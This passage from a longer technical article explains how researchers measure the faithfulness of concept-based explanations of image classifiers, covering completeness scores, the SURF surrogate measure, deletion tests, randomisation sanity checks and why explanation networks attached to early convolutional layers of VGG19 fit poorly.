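A completeness score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they are as accurate as the classifier's own. Four concepts scored 0.97 for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the accuracy using the concepts was 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8%.

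Guessing can often match the classifier's prediction, which inflates class agreement. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing removes this floor. If we apply the same adjustment to the room results of Qi and colleagues, with a floor of 80%, the SRAE's class agreement of 94.8% becomes (94.8 − 80) / 20 = 0.74, and the classic autoencoder's 88.4% becomes 0.42. This makes both the gap between the two methods and the SRAE's shortfall from perfect agreement look much larger.

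Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues point out a different weakness of completeness in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026): it compares predictions from the concepts with the true labels, not with the classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 images, and predictions from the concepts correct five of its mistakes but get wrong five images that it got right. Both are 90% accurate, so completeness is 1, even though their predictions differ on ten images. An explanation should also reproduce the classifier's mistakes, and class agreement checks for this.

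Yeh and colleagues introduced the completeness score because a list of important concepts can leave out something essential. In their example, a classifier outputs 1 when an odd number of properties are present, and each property is independently present in half of the inputs. Someone who knows all the properties except one can only guess the output, so that list has a completeness of 0, and adding the missing property raises it to 1.

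Yeh and colleagues also tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Participants looked at examples of each discovered concept and chose the shape the examples had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from the concepts trained for completeness, but only three from the concepts found by ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images and ranks the clusters by importance. The study was small, with eight people testing each method, but its correct answers were known, unlike those in the bird and room experiments.

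Concepts can have a high completeness score and still make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues suggest this may happen because the classifier relies on concepts that are hard to explain. Another possibility is that the concepts merely encode the classifier's output.

The score also requires training a new network for each set of concepts, which *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) describes as potentially time-intensive. That paper shows that the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, needs no training. The main term of the score is then the accuracy of the best rule for guessing the prediction from the concept. If half the images contain the concept, and the classifier predicts yes on 90% of those and 20% of the rest, the best rule is to guess yes when the concept is present and no otherwise. This rule matches the classifier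 on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80%, or 85%, of the images.

Other scores differ mainly in what they replace and how they count errors. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe two that were introduced with ICE, the method based on matrix factorisation. One divides the error in the true class's logit by the size of that logit, so an error of 0.5 counts as about 4% for a logit of 12 and 50% for a logit of 1. This makes it easier to compare classifiers whose logits have different ranges. The other is a class agreement score that recomputes every logit, instead of replacing one, by running the rebuilt activations through the rest of the classifier. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses nearly the same measure for language models and calls it recovery accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja object to scores that require a complicated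 calculation to get from the concepts to the prediction, because a person reading the explanation cannot do that calculation.

### Reconstruction error is a poor substitute

It may seem simpler to measure how well the concepts reconstruct the layer and assume that the prediction will follow. Kůr and colleagues worked out when this is justified. They define three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs. Reconstruction error compares the layer's real activations with the rebuilt ones. Fidelity error compares the classifier's real output with its output when the remaining layers run on the rebuilt activations. Model completeness error is the lowest output error that any function of the concepts could achieve. They prove that

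model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the largest factor by which the remaining layers can amplify a change in the activations. The left-hand inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the remaining layers is itself one function of the concepts, so the best function can't do worse. The right-hand one follows from the definition of L.

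Perfect reconstruction therefore reproduces the prediction exactly, but the size of an imperfect reconstruction's error does not determine how much the prediction changes. Some units affect the output more than others, as with matrix factorisation, and errors in different units can cancel out. Suppose the rest of the classifier computes 3a + 4b from two activations, so that L is 5, the length of the vector (3, 4). An error of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and changes the output by 5, while an error of (0.8, −0.6) has the same length but changes the output by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

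Kůr and colleagues measured this gap on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, using five methods to extract 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit set by the reconstruction error. Earlier in the network, after the last convolutional block, it was about a tenth. Most of the reconstruction errors were in directions that had little effect on the output.

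Yeh and colleagues warn that when many nonlinear layers follow the reconstructed layer, a small reconstruction error can lead to a very different prediction, just as tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier.

The SRAE does not run its rebuilt activations through the classifier, so the limit based on reconstruction error does not apply to it. Its linear predictor is one possible function of the concepts, so its error, measured in the same way, can't be lower than the model completeness error. A low error therefore shows that the five features contain most of the information about the logit. A high error could mean either that the information is missing or that a weighted sum can't extract it. In the ResNet-50 tests, fitting new functions to the concepts reduced the output error by at most about 9%, which suggests that information was missing. But those tests used layers followed only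 by averaging and a linear step, whereas the SRAE's attachment layer is followed by further nonlinear processing.

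## Testing whether a good faithfulness score means a faithful explanation

Five concept features can reproduce a classifier's logit for a goldfinch even if the classifier doesn't recognise goldfinches by those concepts. Scores for error and class agreement measure only whether the explanation gives the same output as the classifier, not whether the classifier reaches that output through those concepts. The scores can be perfect even for meaningless concepts, as long as the surrogate (the rule that turns concepts back into a prediction) is flexible enough.

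### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and someone defines two "concepts" with random weights, a + 2b and 3a − b. For an image with a = 2 and b = 1, the concepts equal 4 and 5. Neither number corresponds to anything a person could name. But a surrogate can solve the two equations, recover a = (4 + 2 × 5) / 7 = 2 and b = (3 × 4 − 5) / 7 = 1, and run the rest of the classifier on the result, so its predictions will match the classifier's on every image.

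*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. If a layer's activations vary in only m independent directions and the rest of the classifier is linear up to the softmax, then m random concepts are enough to recover every prediction exactly. m can be fairly small, because a layer with thousands of units may vary in far fewer directions.

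One study examined models that convert a trained network's activations into scores for named concepts, such as "striped", and feed those scores to a newly trained classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested what happens when the surrogate cannot adapt to bad concepts. They used artificial images of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, so they knew the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts. One set of concept detectors, trained on images that looked very different from the test images, was right 77% of the time. A classifier trained on the detectors' outputs still reached 100% accuracy, but the correct rule applied to the same outputs reached 21%. With concept labels from an automatic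 object detector, the trained classifier again reached 100%, while the correct rule reached 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

These models replace a classifier's last step instead of explaining it, and Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept faithful when its score matches its name. The problem still applies to explanations, because any surrogate trained on the concepts can learn to compensate for their faults.

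Sparse autoencoders for language models have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoders at or near random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variance in the activations.

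### SURF: a deliberately simple surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja propose a faithfulness measure called SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness, which limits what the surrogate can do. They set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, so that a reader could do the same calculation.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance given to each concept. Otherwise, wrong importances would not affect the score.
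- The error should cover all the classes, since an explanation can get the top class right and the others badly wrong.

The scores introduced with ICE and with Yeh and colleagues' completeness method meet none of these requirements. Both use predictions made from reconstructed activations, leave out the importances, and count errors only for the correct or predicted class.

SURF's surrogate is a weighted sum with nothing to train:

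predicted logit for class i = αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂cᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖcᵢₖ

Each c is the amount of one concept in the image, and each α is that concept's importance for the class. The formula copies the form of the classifier's own final layer. Suppose this layer computes a class's logit from two activations with weights 3 and 4. For activations of 2 and 1, the logit is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The weights form a vector of length 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The amount of activation in that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and multiplying it by the length gives 10 again. The final layer can therefore serve as an explanation with one concept per class, where the direction is the concept and the length is its importance. (The layer also adds a constant for each class, which the surrogate can add too.)

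SURF has two error measures:

logit error = average over images and classes of |logit − predicted logit|

probability error = average over images of ½ × the sum over classes of |probability − predicted probability|

The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to different classes than the classifier does. If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the differences add up to 0.8 and the error is half that, 0.4. Both rank the same class first, so a score based only on the top class would be perfect.

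Each measure can catch errors that the other misses. With many classes, a large error in the top logit hardly changes the average logit error. When one class dominates, large errors in the other logits may barely change the softmax probabilities.

### Randomising the explanation

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three explanations whose ranking they already knew. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The first explanation was exact and used the weights of the network's own final layer. The second kept the same concepts but replaced their importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the third also replaced the concepts with random directions. A sound measure should give the exact explanation a perfect score and give worse scores as more of the explanation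 becomes random.

The table shows averages over ten runs. Top-1 agreement is the share of images for which the surrogate and the classifier predict the same class.

| Explanation | Surrogate | Top-1 agreement | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | SURF | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | ICE | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | Completeness | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
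| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random importances | Completeness | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Fully random | SURF | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |
| Fully random | ICE | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| Fully random | Completeness | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate doesn't use the importances, so it gives a perfect score even when they are random. The completeness surrogate has about a million trained weights, and its top-1 agreement was far higher for random concepts than for exact ones. This suggests its score depended more on how its training went than on the concepts.

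With SURF's surrogate, random importances left top-1 agreement at 97.5% but raised the probability error from 0 to 0.862. The error probably rose partly because the random importances were much too small, which left the correct class's logit off by 83% on average. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives one class a logit of 10 and the rest 0. The top class then has a probability of 99.6%. If the surrogate shrinks its logit to 1.7, it still ranks first, but its probability drops to about 5%. The correlation between the classifier's and the surrogate's rankings of the classes also fell from 1 to 0.13, which scale alone doesn't explain.

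The test favours SURF in one respect, because the exact explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate and so gets a perfect SURF score by construction. The comparison between exact and random importances is stronger evidence, because readers see those importances and a faithfulness measure should give a worse score when they are wrong.

### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept as a group of directions rather than a single direction, and CDISCO gets its directions from a standard matrix decomposition. ConceptSHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method.

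| Method | Top-1 agreement | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |

The top four methods agree with the classifier on about 99% of images, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They suggest that most of the methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only images of that class. A score over all classes also depends on what goldfinch concepts predict for a photograph of a duck, and these methods never used ducks to find the goldfinch concepts. The SRAE avoids this problem because each species' network also trains on photographs of other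 birds.

The results also depend on the classifier. On VGG11, a smaller relative of the networks that Qi and colleagues explained, the sparse autoencoder had a probability error of 0.567 and a top-1 agreement of 62.4%. ICE had a slightly higher probability error of 0.616 but agreed with the classifier on 93.7% of images, so the two scores rank the methods differently on this network. Using more concepts did not reliably help. On the ResNet-50, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew.

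Some of the poor scores may come from SURF using importances in a way they weren't designed for. SURF multiplies each concept by its importance and adds up the results, but CRAFT's importances measure how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. CRAFT could therefore rank its concepts correctly and still get a high SURF error. Kumar and Ahuja's requirements imply, however, that an explanation is missing a step if readers can't get from its importances to the prediction.

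### What the requirements imply for the SRAE

Kumar and Ahuja did not test the SRAE, so any judgment about whether it meets their requirements has to be inferred from its design. The SRAE's predictor is a weighted sum of five features, which makes it as simple as SURF's surrogate, and it uses the same weights that a reader sees. It therefore meets the first two requirements.

Meeting the third would require running all 200 bird networks on each photograph to predict every logit. The SRAE's average error is 0.166. If every prediction were within that distance of the real logit, the odds of any group of classes could change by a factor of at most 1.39, and their total probability by at most about 0.08. But the errors could be larger on photographs of the species being explained, since those photographs barely affect the average.

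A more serious problem is that the complexity may have moved from the surrogate into the concepts. Most methods in the benchmark compute the amount of a concept as a weighted sum of activations. An SRAE computes it with a nonlinear encoder that is too large for anyone to read. SURF measures a surrogate's complexity only from the concepts onwards, so it would leave out the encoder's complexity.

A good match is also weaker evidence that an explanation is right when the encoder is powerful, because a powerful encoder may be able to make a wrong explanation fit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a strong enough nonlinear mapping can match a neural network to any proposed account of how it works.

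SURF also gives a perfect score to the useless explanation that copies the logit. In the randomisation test, the exact explanation has one concept per class, which is the logit divided by a fixed number, apart from the constant. SURF is not meant to catch this, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend also assessing whether people can understand the concepts.

SURF applies only to a classifier's final layer, where a weighted sum can represent the remaining computation exactly. The SRAE attaches two layers earlier, before further nonlinear steps. At that layer, a linear surrogate could have a high error even with the right concepts, because the classifier does not combine them linearly. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work.

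### Deleting and inserting concepts

A different kind of test changes the classifier's activations and observes whether its output changes. If the classifier relies on a concept, removing that concept should hurt its accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues used this approach to evaluate FACE, which describes the activations as amounts of 25 concepts. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the concepts by importance.
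2. Set the amount of the most important concept to zero, then the top two, and so on until none are left.
3. After each deletion, rebuild the activations from the remaining concepts.
4. Run the rest of the classifier on the rebuilt activations and record its accuracy.

deletion score = sum of the drops in accuracy after each deletion / (number of concepts + 1)

With three concepts, if accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, then 10%, then 0%, the drops from the starting accuracy are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and the score is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. A higher score means that accuracy falls sooner. The insertion test starts with every concept at zero and restores them in order of importance. Its score is the area under the accuracy curve, which is high when restoring a few concepts is enough to recover the right answers.

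Bhusal and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 on 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes. FACE's deletion score was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for ICE. The insertion scores were closer, at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.91. On COCO photographs, FACE again had the best deletion score, at 0.89 compared with 0.69 and 0.63.

FACE's lead was much smaller on CelebA, a set of face photographs that Bhusal and colleagues sorted into four classes. The deletion scores were 0.64 for FACE, 0.60 for CRAFT and 0.37 for ICE. They attribute the lower scores to the small number of classes. Part of the reason may be that accuracy can't fall as far with four classes as with 1,000. With every concept deleted, the classifier gives the same answer for every image, which is right a quarter of the time if the four classes are equally common. Deletion scores from different datasets are therefore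 not directly comparable.

These scores also favour explanations in which one concept accounts for most of the prediction. A single concept that copied the logit would score very well on both tests, because deleting it would ruin the prediction and inserting it would restore it. Like SURF, these tests do not show that the concepts are informative. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a user study of FACE as a limitation.

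The same test would be meaningless on the SRAE's own predictor. The predicted logit is a sum of feature contributions, so deleting the goldfinch's plumage feature lowers it by exactly that feature's contribution, 63.1. This calculation doesn't involve the classifier. To test whether the classifier uses the plumage, researchers would have to change the photograph or the attachment layer and run the classifier again.

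### Objections to deletion, and the replies

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting a concept to zero is meant to remove it and leave the others unchanged, but a value of zero may not mean the concept is absent. Suppose a plumage concept ranges from 5 to 9 in goldfinches and averages 4 in other birds. Setting it to zero makes the image less like a goldfinch than almost any real bird, so the drop in accuracy exaggerates how much the classifier relies on plumage. Averaging over realistic values would be more accurate but would take much more computation.

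The other reason is that deletion can produce activations unlike any that real images produce. A nonlinear network may behave unpredictably on them, so a drop in accuracy may come from these unusual activations rather than from the loss of the concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features.

Grant and colleagues show that combining coordinates from two normal activations can easily produce an abnormal one. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the highest point gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle because it is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. They also tested three common ways of altering a network's activations, and all three moved the activations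 away from their natural distribution.

Grant and colleagues argue that unnatural activations are sometimes harmless. If the next layer only uses the sum of two activations, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other doesn't change that layer's output. But an unnatural activation can be harmful when it switches on a part of the network that normally stays inactive, because the output may then seem to confirm a false explanation. They propose a training penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. In a test on a language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention.

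Researchers have developed several ways to deal with these problems in deletion tests, some of them originally for tests that delete parts of the input. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAR, a test that retrains the model after removing the content, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining the model.

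Other researchers keep the simple deletion but add controls. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) repeats the test with three replacement values (zero, a uniform value and the training average) and also deletes in random order and in reversed order. If a method leads only with zero, the lead may come from that choice of value. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing the same number of concepts chosen at random.

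Comparing with random deletions partly addresses the objection. If deleting three random concepts lowers accuracy by 10 points and deleting the top three lowers it by 60, unfamiliar activations are unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the top concepts may have larger values, in which case deleting them would disturb the activations more. A fairer control would match the size of the disturbance as well as the number of concepts.

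With these controls, deletion is most useful for comparing rankings of the same concepts, because the same artefacts affect every ranking. *FaCT* (2025) uses it this way to compare measures of importance. Comparisons between methods with different concepts are harder to trust. HU-MCD appeared more faithful than MCD in its developers' deletion test, but Kumar and Ahuja found using SURF that it was more faithful only when both methods used few concepts.

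### Faithfulness varies from concept to concept

An average score for a whole explanation can hide large differences between its concepts. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model that answered questions about each image.

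Each image was divided into about seven regions, and 50 copies were made with some regions blacked out. For each concept, the test measured the correlation between how strongly the blackout affected the concept's region and how much the concept's score changed. A correlation near 1 means the score responds mainly to the right evidence.

For the vision-language model, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels across all four datasets, from 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions, and from 0.17 to 0.38 for the optic disc. MedSAM had a different pattern, with a correlation of 0.62 for lesions in one dataset but only 0.13 for vessels in another. A doctor could therefore reasonably rely on one concept from a system and not on another.

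The study used only ten images from each dataset, so the exact values are uncertain. Mollapour and colleagues also acknowledge that black patches are not realistic changes to a retina. The test shows whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image, not whether a classifier uses that concept to make a diagnosis.

Another part of their method conflicts with SURF's first requirement. To estimate which regions affect each concept, they fitted several surrogates and chose XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, because it fitted best. For MedSAM, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the concept scores, against 65% for a weighted sum. Such a surrogate may describe the concept's behaviour more accurately, but it is harder to follow. This choice doesn't affect the correlations, which are calculated without the surrogate.

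Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that models trained on labels from their automatic object detector faithfully represented "triangle" and "blue", which the detector labelled perfectly, but not the concepts it labelled badly.

### A sequence of checks

Four checks can show whether to trust a good faithfulness score. The examples use the SRAE, but the checks also work for other concept-based explanations.

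1. Replace the concepts with random ones. For an SRAE, this means using an untrained encoder of the same size, refitting only the linear predictor and comparing the test errors. If the random version comes close, the score is not evidence for the learned concepts. An SRAE would probably pass, because five random numbers can't preserve much of a 4,096-unit layer. The check is harder to pass with hundreds of concepts.

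2. Shuffle the importances. Keep the concept features but swap their weights, so that the goldfinch's plumage feature gets the forehead's weight, for example. The error should rise clearly. If it stays the same, as it did with ICE's surrogate, the score does not test the importances that readers see. Several shuffles are necessary, because some will swap weights that are almost equal.

3. Measure the errors on all classes. Predict every logit and report both the logit error and the probability error, with separate results for images of the explained class.

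4. Randomise the explained network. Give the layers after the attachment layer random weights and build the explanation again. A low error on this network is not a failure, because an explanation network can learn to match a meaningless logit too. What matters is whether the concepts and their heat maps change. If they look the same as before, they do not depend on how the trained classifier used that layer. ICE and CRAFT would fail this part of the check by design, since they find their concepts from the activations alone and use the later layers only to rank them. Randomising the earlier layers as well then tests whether the concepts depend on anything the network has learned, or only on edges and colours already present in the photographs.

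## Choosing the layer, and why early convolutional layers are harder to explain

Qi and colleagues reached their error of 0.166 by attaching the explanation network to VGG19's first fully connected layer, where only two layers of weights remain before the logit. An explanation at that point covers only the end of the classifier's calculation. It does not show how the 16 earlier convolutional layers turn pixels into evidence for a goldfinch.

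The explanation network can be attached to any layer, and an earlier layer would let it explain more of the classifier's calculation. But concepts are more abstract closer to the output, and Qi and colleagues expected that a few features could match the prediction more easily there. Their tests on convolutional layers confirmed that the match gets worse further from the output.

### Results at the five pooling layers

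For these tests, Qi and colleagues built a convolutional explanation network and attached it in turn to each of VGG19's five pooling layers, pool1 to pool5. The network has three convolutional layers for encoding, three for decoding, one fully connected layer and five concept features. All its filters are 1 by 1, so each takes a weighted sum of the activations at only one position.

The table shows the average difference between the predicted and real logits for the birds. The last row is the ordinary SRAE.

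| Attachment layer | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 2.63 | 10.88 | 8.3 |
| pool2 | 3.53 | 9.16 | 5.6 |
| pool3 | 4.07 | 8.94 | 4.9 |
| pool4 | 2.61 | 5.85 | 3.2 |
| pool5 | 2.77 | 3.95 | 1.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.081 | 0.166 | 0.1 |

The test error at pool1 is about a fifth of the bird logits' usual range. Even at pool5, the error is only slightly lower than the 4.00 that the classic autoencoder scored at the fully connected layer without learning to predict the logit. Qi and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation is difficult to build from convolutional features alone, and that an unfaithful explanation no longer explains the classifier.

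The test error falls steadily towards the output, but the training error is slightly lower at pool1 than at pool5. At every pooling layer, the training error is more than 30 times the SRAE's. The gap between the test and training errors, which is a sign of overfitting, shrinks from 8.3 to 1.2. Any explanation must therefore cover both why the network fits even its training images poorly at every pooling layer and why it overfits more at the early ones.

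Qi and colleagues ran a smaller test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a two-layer network that classified 98.70% of the test digits correctly. They attached a convolutional explanation network with a single encoding layer to the classifier's last pooling layer. The error was 1.20 on training images and 2.04 on test images. They attribute the lower error to the simpler classifier, but they don't report the range of the digit logits, so 2.04 may not be a smaller relative error than the 3.95 on the birds.

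The features for the digit 4 were easy to understand. The most important one responded to two vertical lines, and the next to a horizontal line in the middle. In images of other digits, horizontal lines at the top and bottom least suggested a 4. These features are a sensible description of a 4, but with errors this large, they may not describe how the classifier recognises one.

### Possible causes

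The next table gives the figures for VGG19, derived from its standard design. Grid sizes are listed as width, height and number of filters.

| Layer | Activation grid | Activations | Receptive field, in pixels | Layers of weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 | 6 | 17 |
| pool2 | 56 × 56 × 128 | 401,408 | 16 | 15 |
| pool3 | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200,704 | 52 | 11 |
| pool4 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 124 | 7 |
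| pool5 | 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 | 268 | 3 |
| First fully connected layer | none | 4,096 | whole image | 2 |

Missing information cannot be a cause, because the classifier computes the logit from each of these layers in turn, so even pool1 contains everything needed to predict it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) explain this with the data processing inequality from information theory. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. A later layer therefore never adds information about the image and can only make the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would need the photograph to recognize the danger in time.

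At pool1, the explanation network has to reproduce the computation of 17 classifier layers with only a few layers of its own. This probably makes the task harder, but it doesn't explain the biggest change in the results, a 24-fold drop in test error from pool5 to the first fully connected layer, which is only one layer later. If the remaining computation were the main problem, training error should also have fallen steadily from pool1 to pool5.

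At pool1, each of the 8,050 training images has 802,816 activations, and only 50 of the images show the species being explained. With so many activations and so few images of the species, some activations will correlate with the logit by chance. For example, one may respond to a bright twig that happens to be in the same corner of several goldfinch photographs. These correlations don't hold on new images.

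The design of the explanation network may make this worse. Qi and colleagues don't explain how it turns a grid into five features. If the encoder produces one map per feature, and the fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position on every map, that layer would have 5 × 112 × 112 = 62,720 weights at pool1 but only 5 × 7 × 7 = 245 at pool5. The number of weights would then shrink from pool1 to pool5, as the gap between training and test error does.

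Alain and Bengio had the same difficulty with Inception v3, another image classifier, whose first few layers have a few million activations. They reduced the number of activations before fitting anything, partly because overfitting would make the measurements meaningless.

Early layers have small receptive fields. An activation at pool1 depends on a patch 6 pixels wide, which can show a spot of yellow but not a forehead. Yellow spots also appear on warblers, leaves and flowers, so no single early feature can distinguish a goldfinch from everything else. The evidence for a goldfinch is in the arrangement of many small patterns, which is hard to summarise in five features.

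A goldfinch's head can be anywhere in the photograph. If heads were spread evenly, the 50 training photographs would provide about one example for every 250 of pool1's 12,544 positions, compared with about one for each of pool5's 49. An explanation network with separate weights for each position would therefore have little chance of learning what a head looks like in most parts of the pool1 grid.

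The 1-by-1 filters add another limit, because they cannot respond to how two patterns are arranged. Suppose an image has four positions in a row, and the classifier gives a logit of 40 when a red patch is directly to the left of a yellow one, and 0 otherwise. Four images test this:

| Red patch | Yellow patch | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Position 2 | 40 |
| Position 3 | Position 4 | 40 |
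| Position 1 | Position 4 | 0 |
| Position 3 | Position 2 | 0 |

Suppose the explanation network scores each position separately and adds up the scores. Together, the two images with a logit of 40 contain red at positions 1 and 3 and yellow at positions 2 and 4, and so do the two images with a logit of 0. The network's predictions must therefore add up to the same total for each pair, although the real totals are 80 and 0. The squared error is smallest when the network predicts 20 for all four images, so each prediction is off by 20, and more training images would not reduce this error.

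The classifier avoids this problem because a 3-by-3 filter covers neighbouring positions, so it can respond to red and yellow only when they appear in the right order. VGG19's first fully connected layer combines all 49 positions of pool5, using about 103 million weights. The error may fall so sharply there because the SRAE starts after the classifier has combined the positions, while the convolutional network at pool5 lacks most of that step. This would also explain why the training error is high at all five pooling layers.

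### What the experiment does not isolate

Qi and colleagues changed both the layer and the design of the explanation network. The SRAE has a fully connected encoder, and the convolutional version has 1-by-1 filters. The difference between 3.95 at pool5 and 0.166 one layer later could come from the layer, the design or both. They report no runs at the pooling layers with a larger network, more training images or more than five features.

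Five features are enough to explain pool5 faithfully. An explanation network could copy the classifier's first fully connected layer and place the trained SRAE on top. Its predictions would be identical to the SRAE's, so its error would also be 0.166. The convolutional network either could not represent such a set of features or did not find it in training. The same construction works at pool1 by copying all 15 layers in between, but the explanation network would then contain most of the classifier.

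A few further experiments could separate the causes:

- Attach a fully connected encoder to pool5. With 800 units in its first layer, as in the SRAE, that layer would need about 20 million weights, which is practical. If the error fell close to 0.166, the 1-by-1 filters would be mostly to blame. At pool1, the same layer would need 642 million weights.
- Train the convolutional network on more images. This should reduce the gap between training and test error if overfitting is the cause, but it should not improve a poor fit to the training images.
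- Keep the design fixed and increase the number of concept features from 5 to 50 or 500. This would show whether early layers need a longer explanation or a different kind of encoder.

### How well each layer predicts the class

Alain and Bengio compared layers of ResNet-50, a classifier with 16 blocks of layers, by fitting linear probes to them. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts an image's class from weighted sums of one layer's activations. It is trained separately and leaves the original network unchanged. Before fitting the probes, Alain and Bengio averaged each filter's activations over all positions. The table shows the share of ImageNet validation images that the probes got wrong.

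| Where the probe attaches | Numbers per image | Error |
|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

Most of the improvement in later probes seems to come from depth rather than from having more inputs. The error fell by 26 percentage points from block 8 to block 13, although the number of inputs stayed the same. From block 7 to block 8, the number of inputs doubled and the error rose slightly.

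The probes support the idea that early layers are harder to predict from, but they don't test explanation networks directly. They predict the correct class from hundreds of numbers, whereas an explanation network predicts the classifier's logit from five. Averaging over positions also discards the arrangement of patterns. This hurts early layers most, because later layers have already turned arrangements into single activations.

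Alain and Bengio describe an experiment by Montavon and colleagues (2011), who compressed each layer of small networks into a limited number of components and then fitted a linear classifier to them. The classifier needed fewer components to perform well at deeper layers. The experiment used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it suggests that a fixed limit of five features is a bigger handicap at an early layer than at a deeper one.

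More recent studies find a similar pattern. *TraNCE* (2025), which uses a nonlinear method to find concepts in CNNs, measures faithfulness at the deepest intermediate layer and the three layers before it, and reports lower faithfulness at the shallower layers. Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 raised faithfulness only marginally. The method was the same at every layer, so a change of design cannot explain the decline, although it might in the bird experiment.

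Middle layers are better for some purposes, though. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses image networks to identify which picture a person was looking at from brain recordings. With each deeper layer, the retrieved pictures more often belonged to the right broad category, such as animals or vehicles. Finding the exact picture worked best at a middle layer and much worse at the last one, because later layers discard details that the category doesn't depend on. An explanation attached to a late layer can therefore reveal little about details that the classifier used earlier and then discarded.

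Most concept-based methods still work on the final layer, as Kumar and Ahuja point out, although interest in intermediate layers is growing.

### Single early features are often readable

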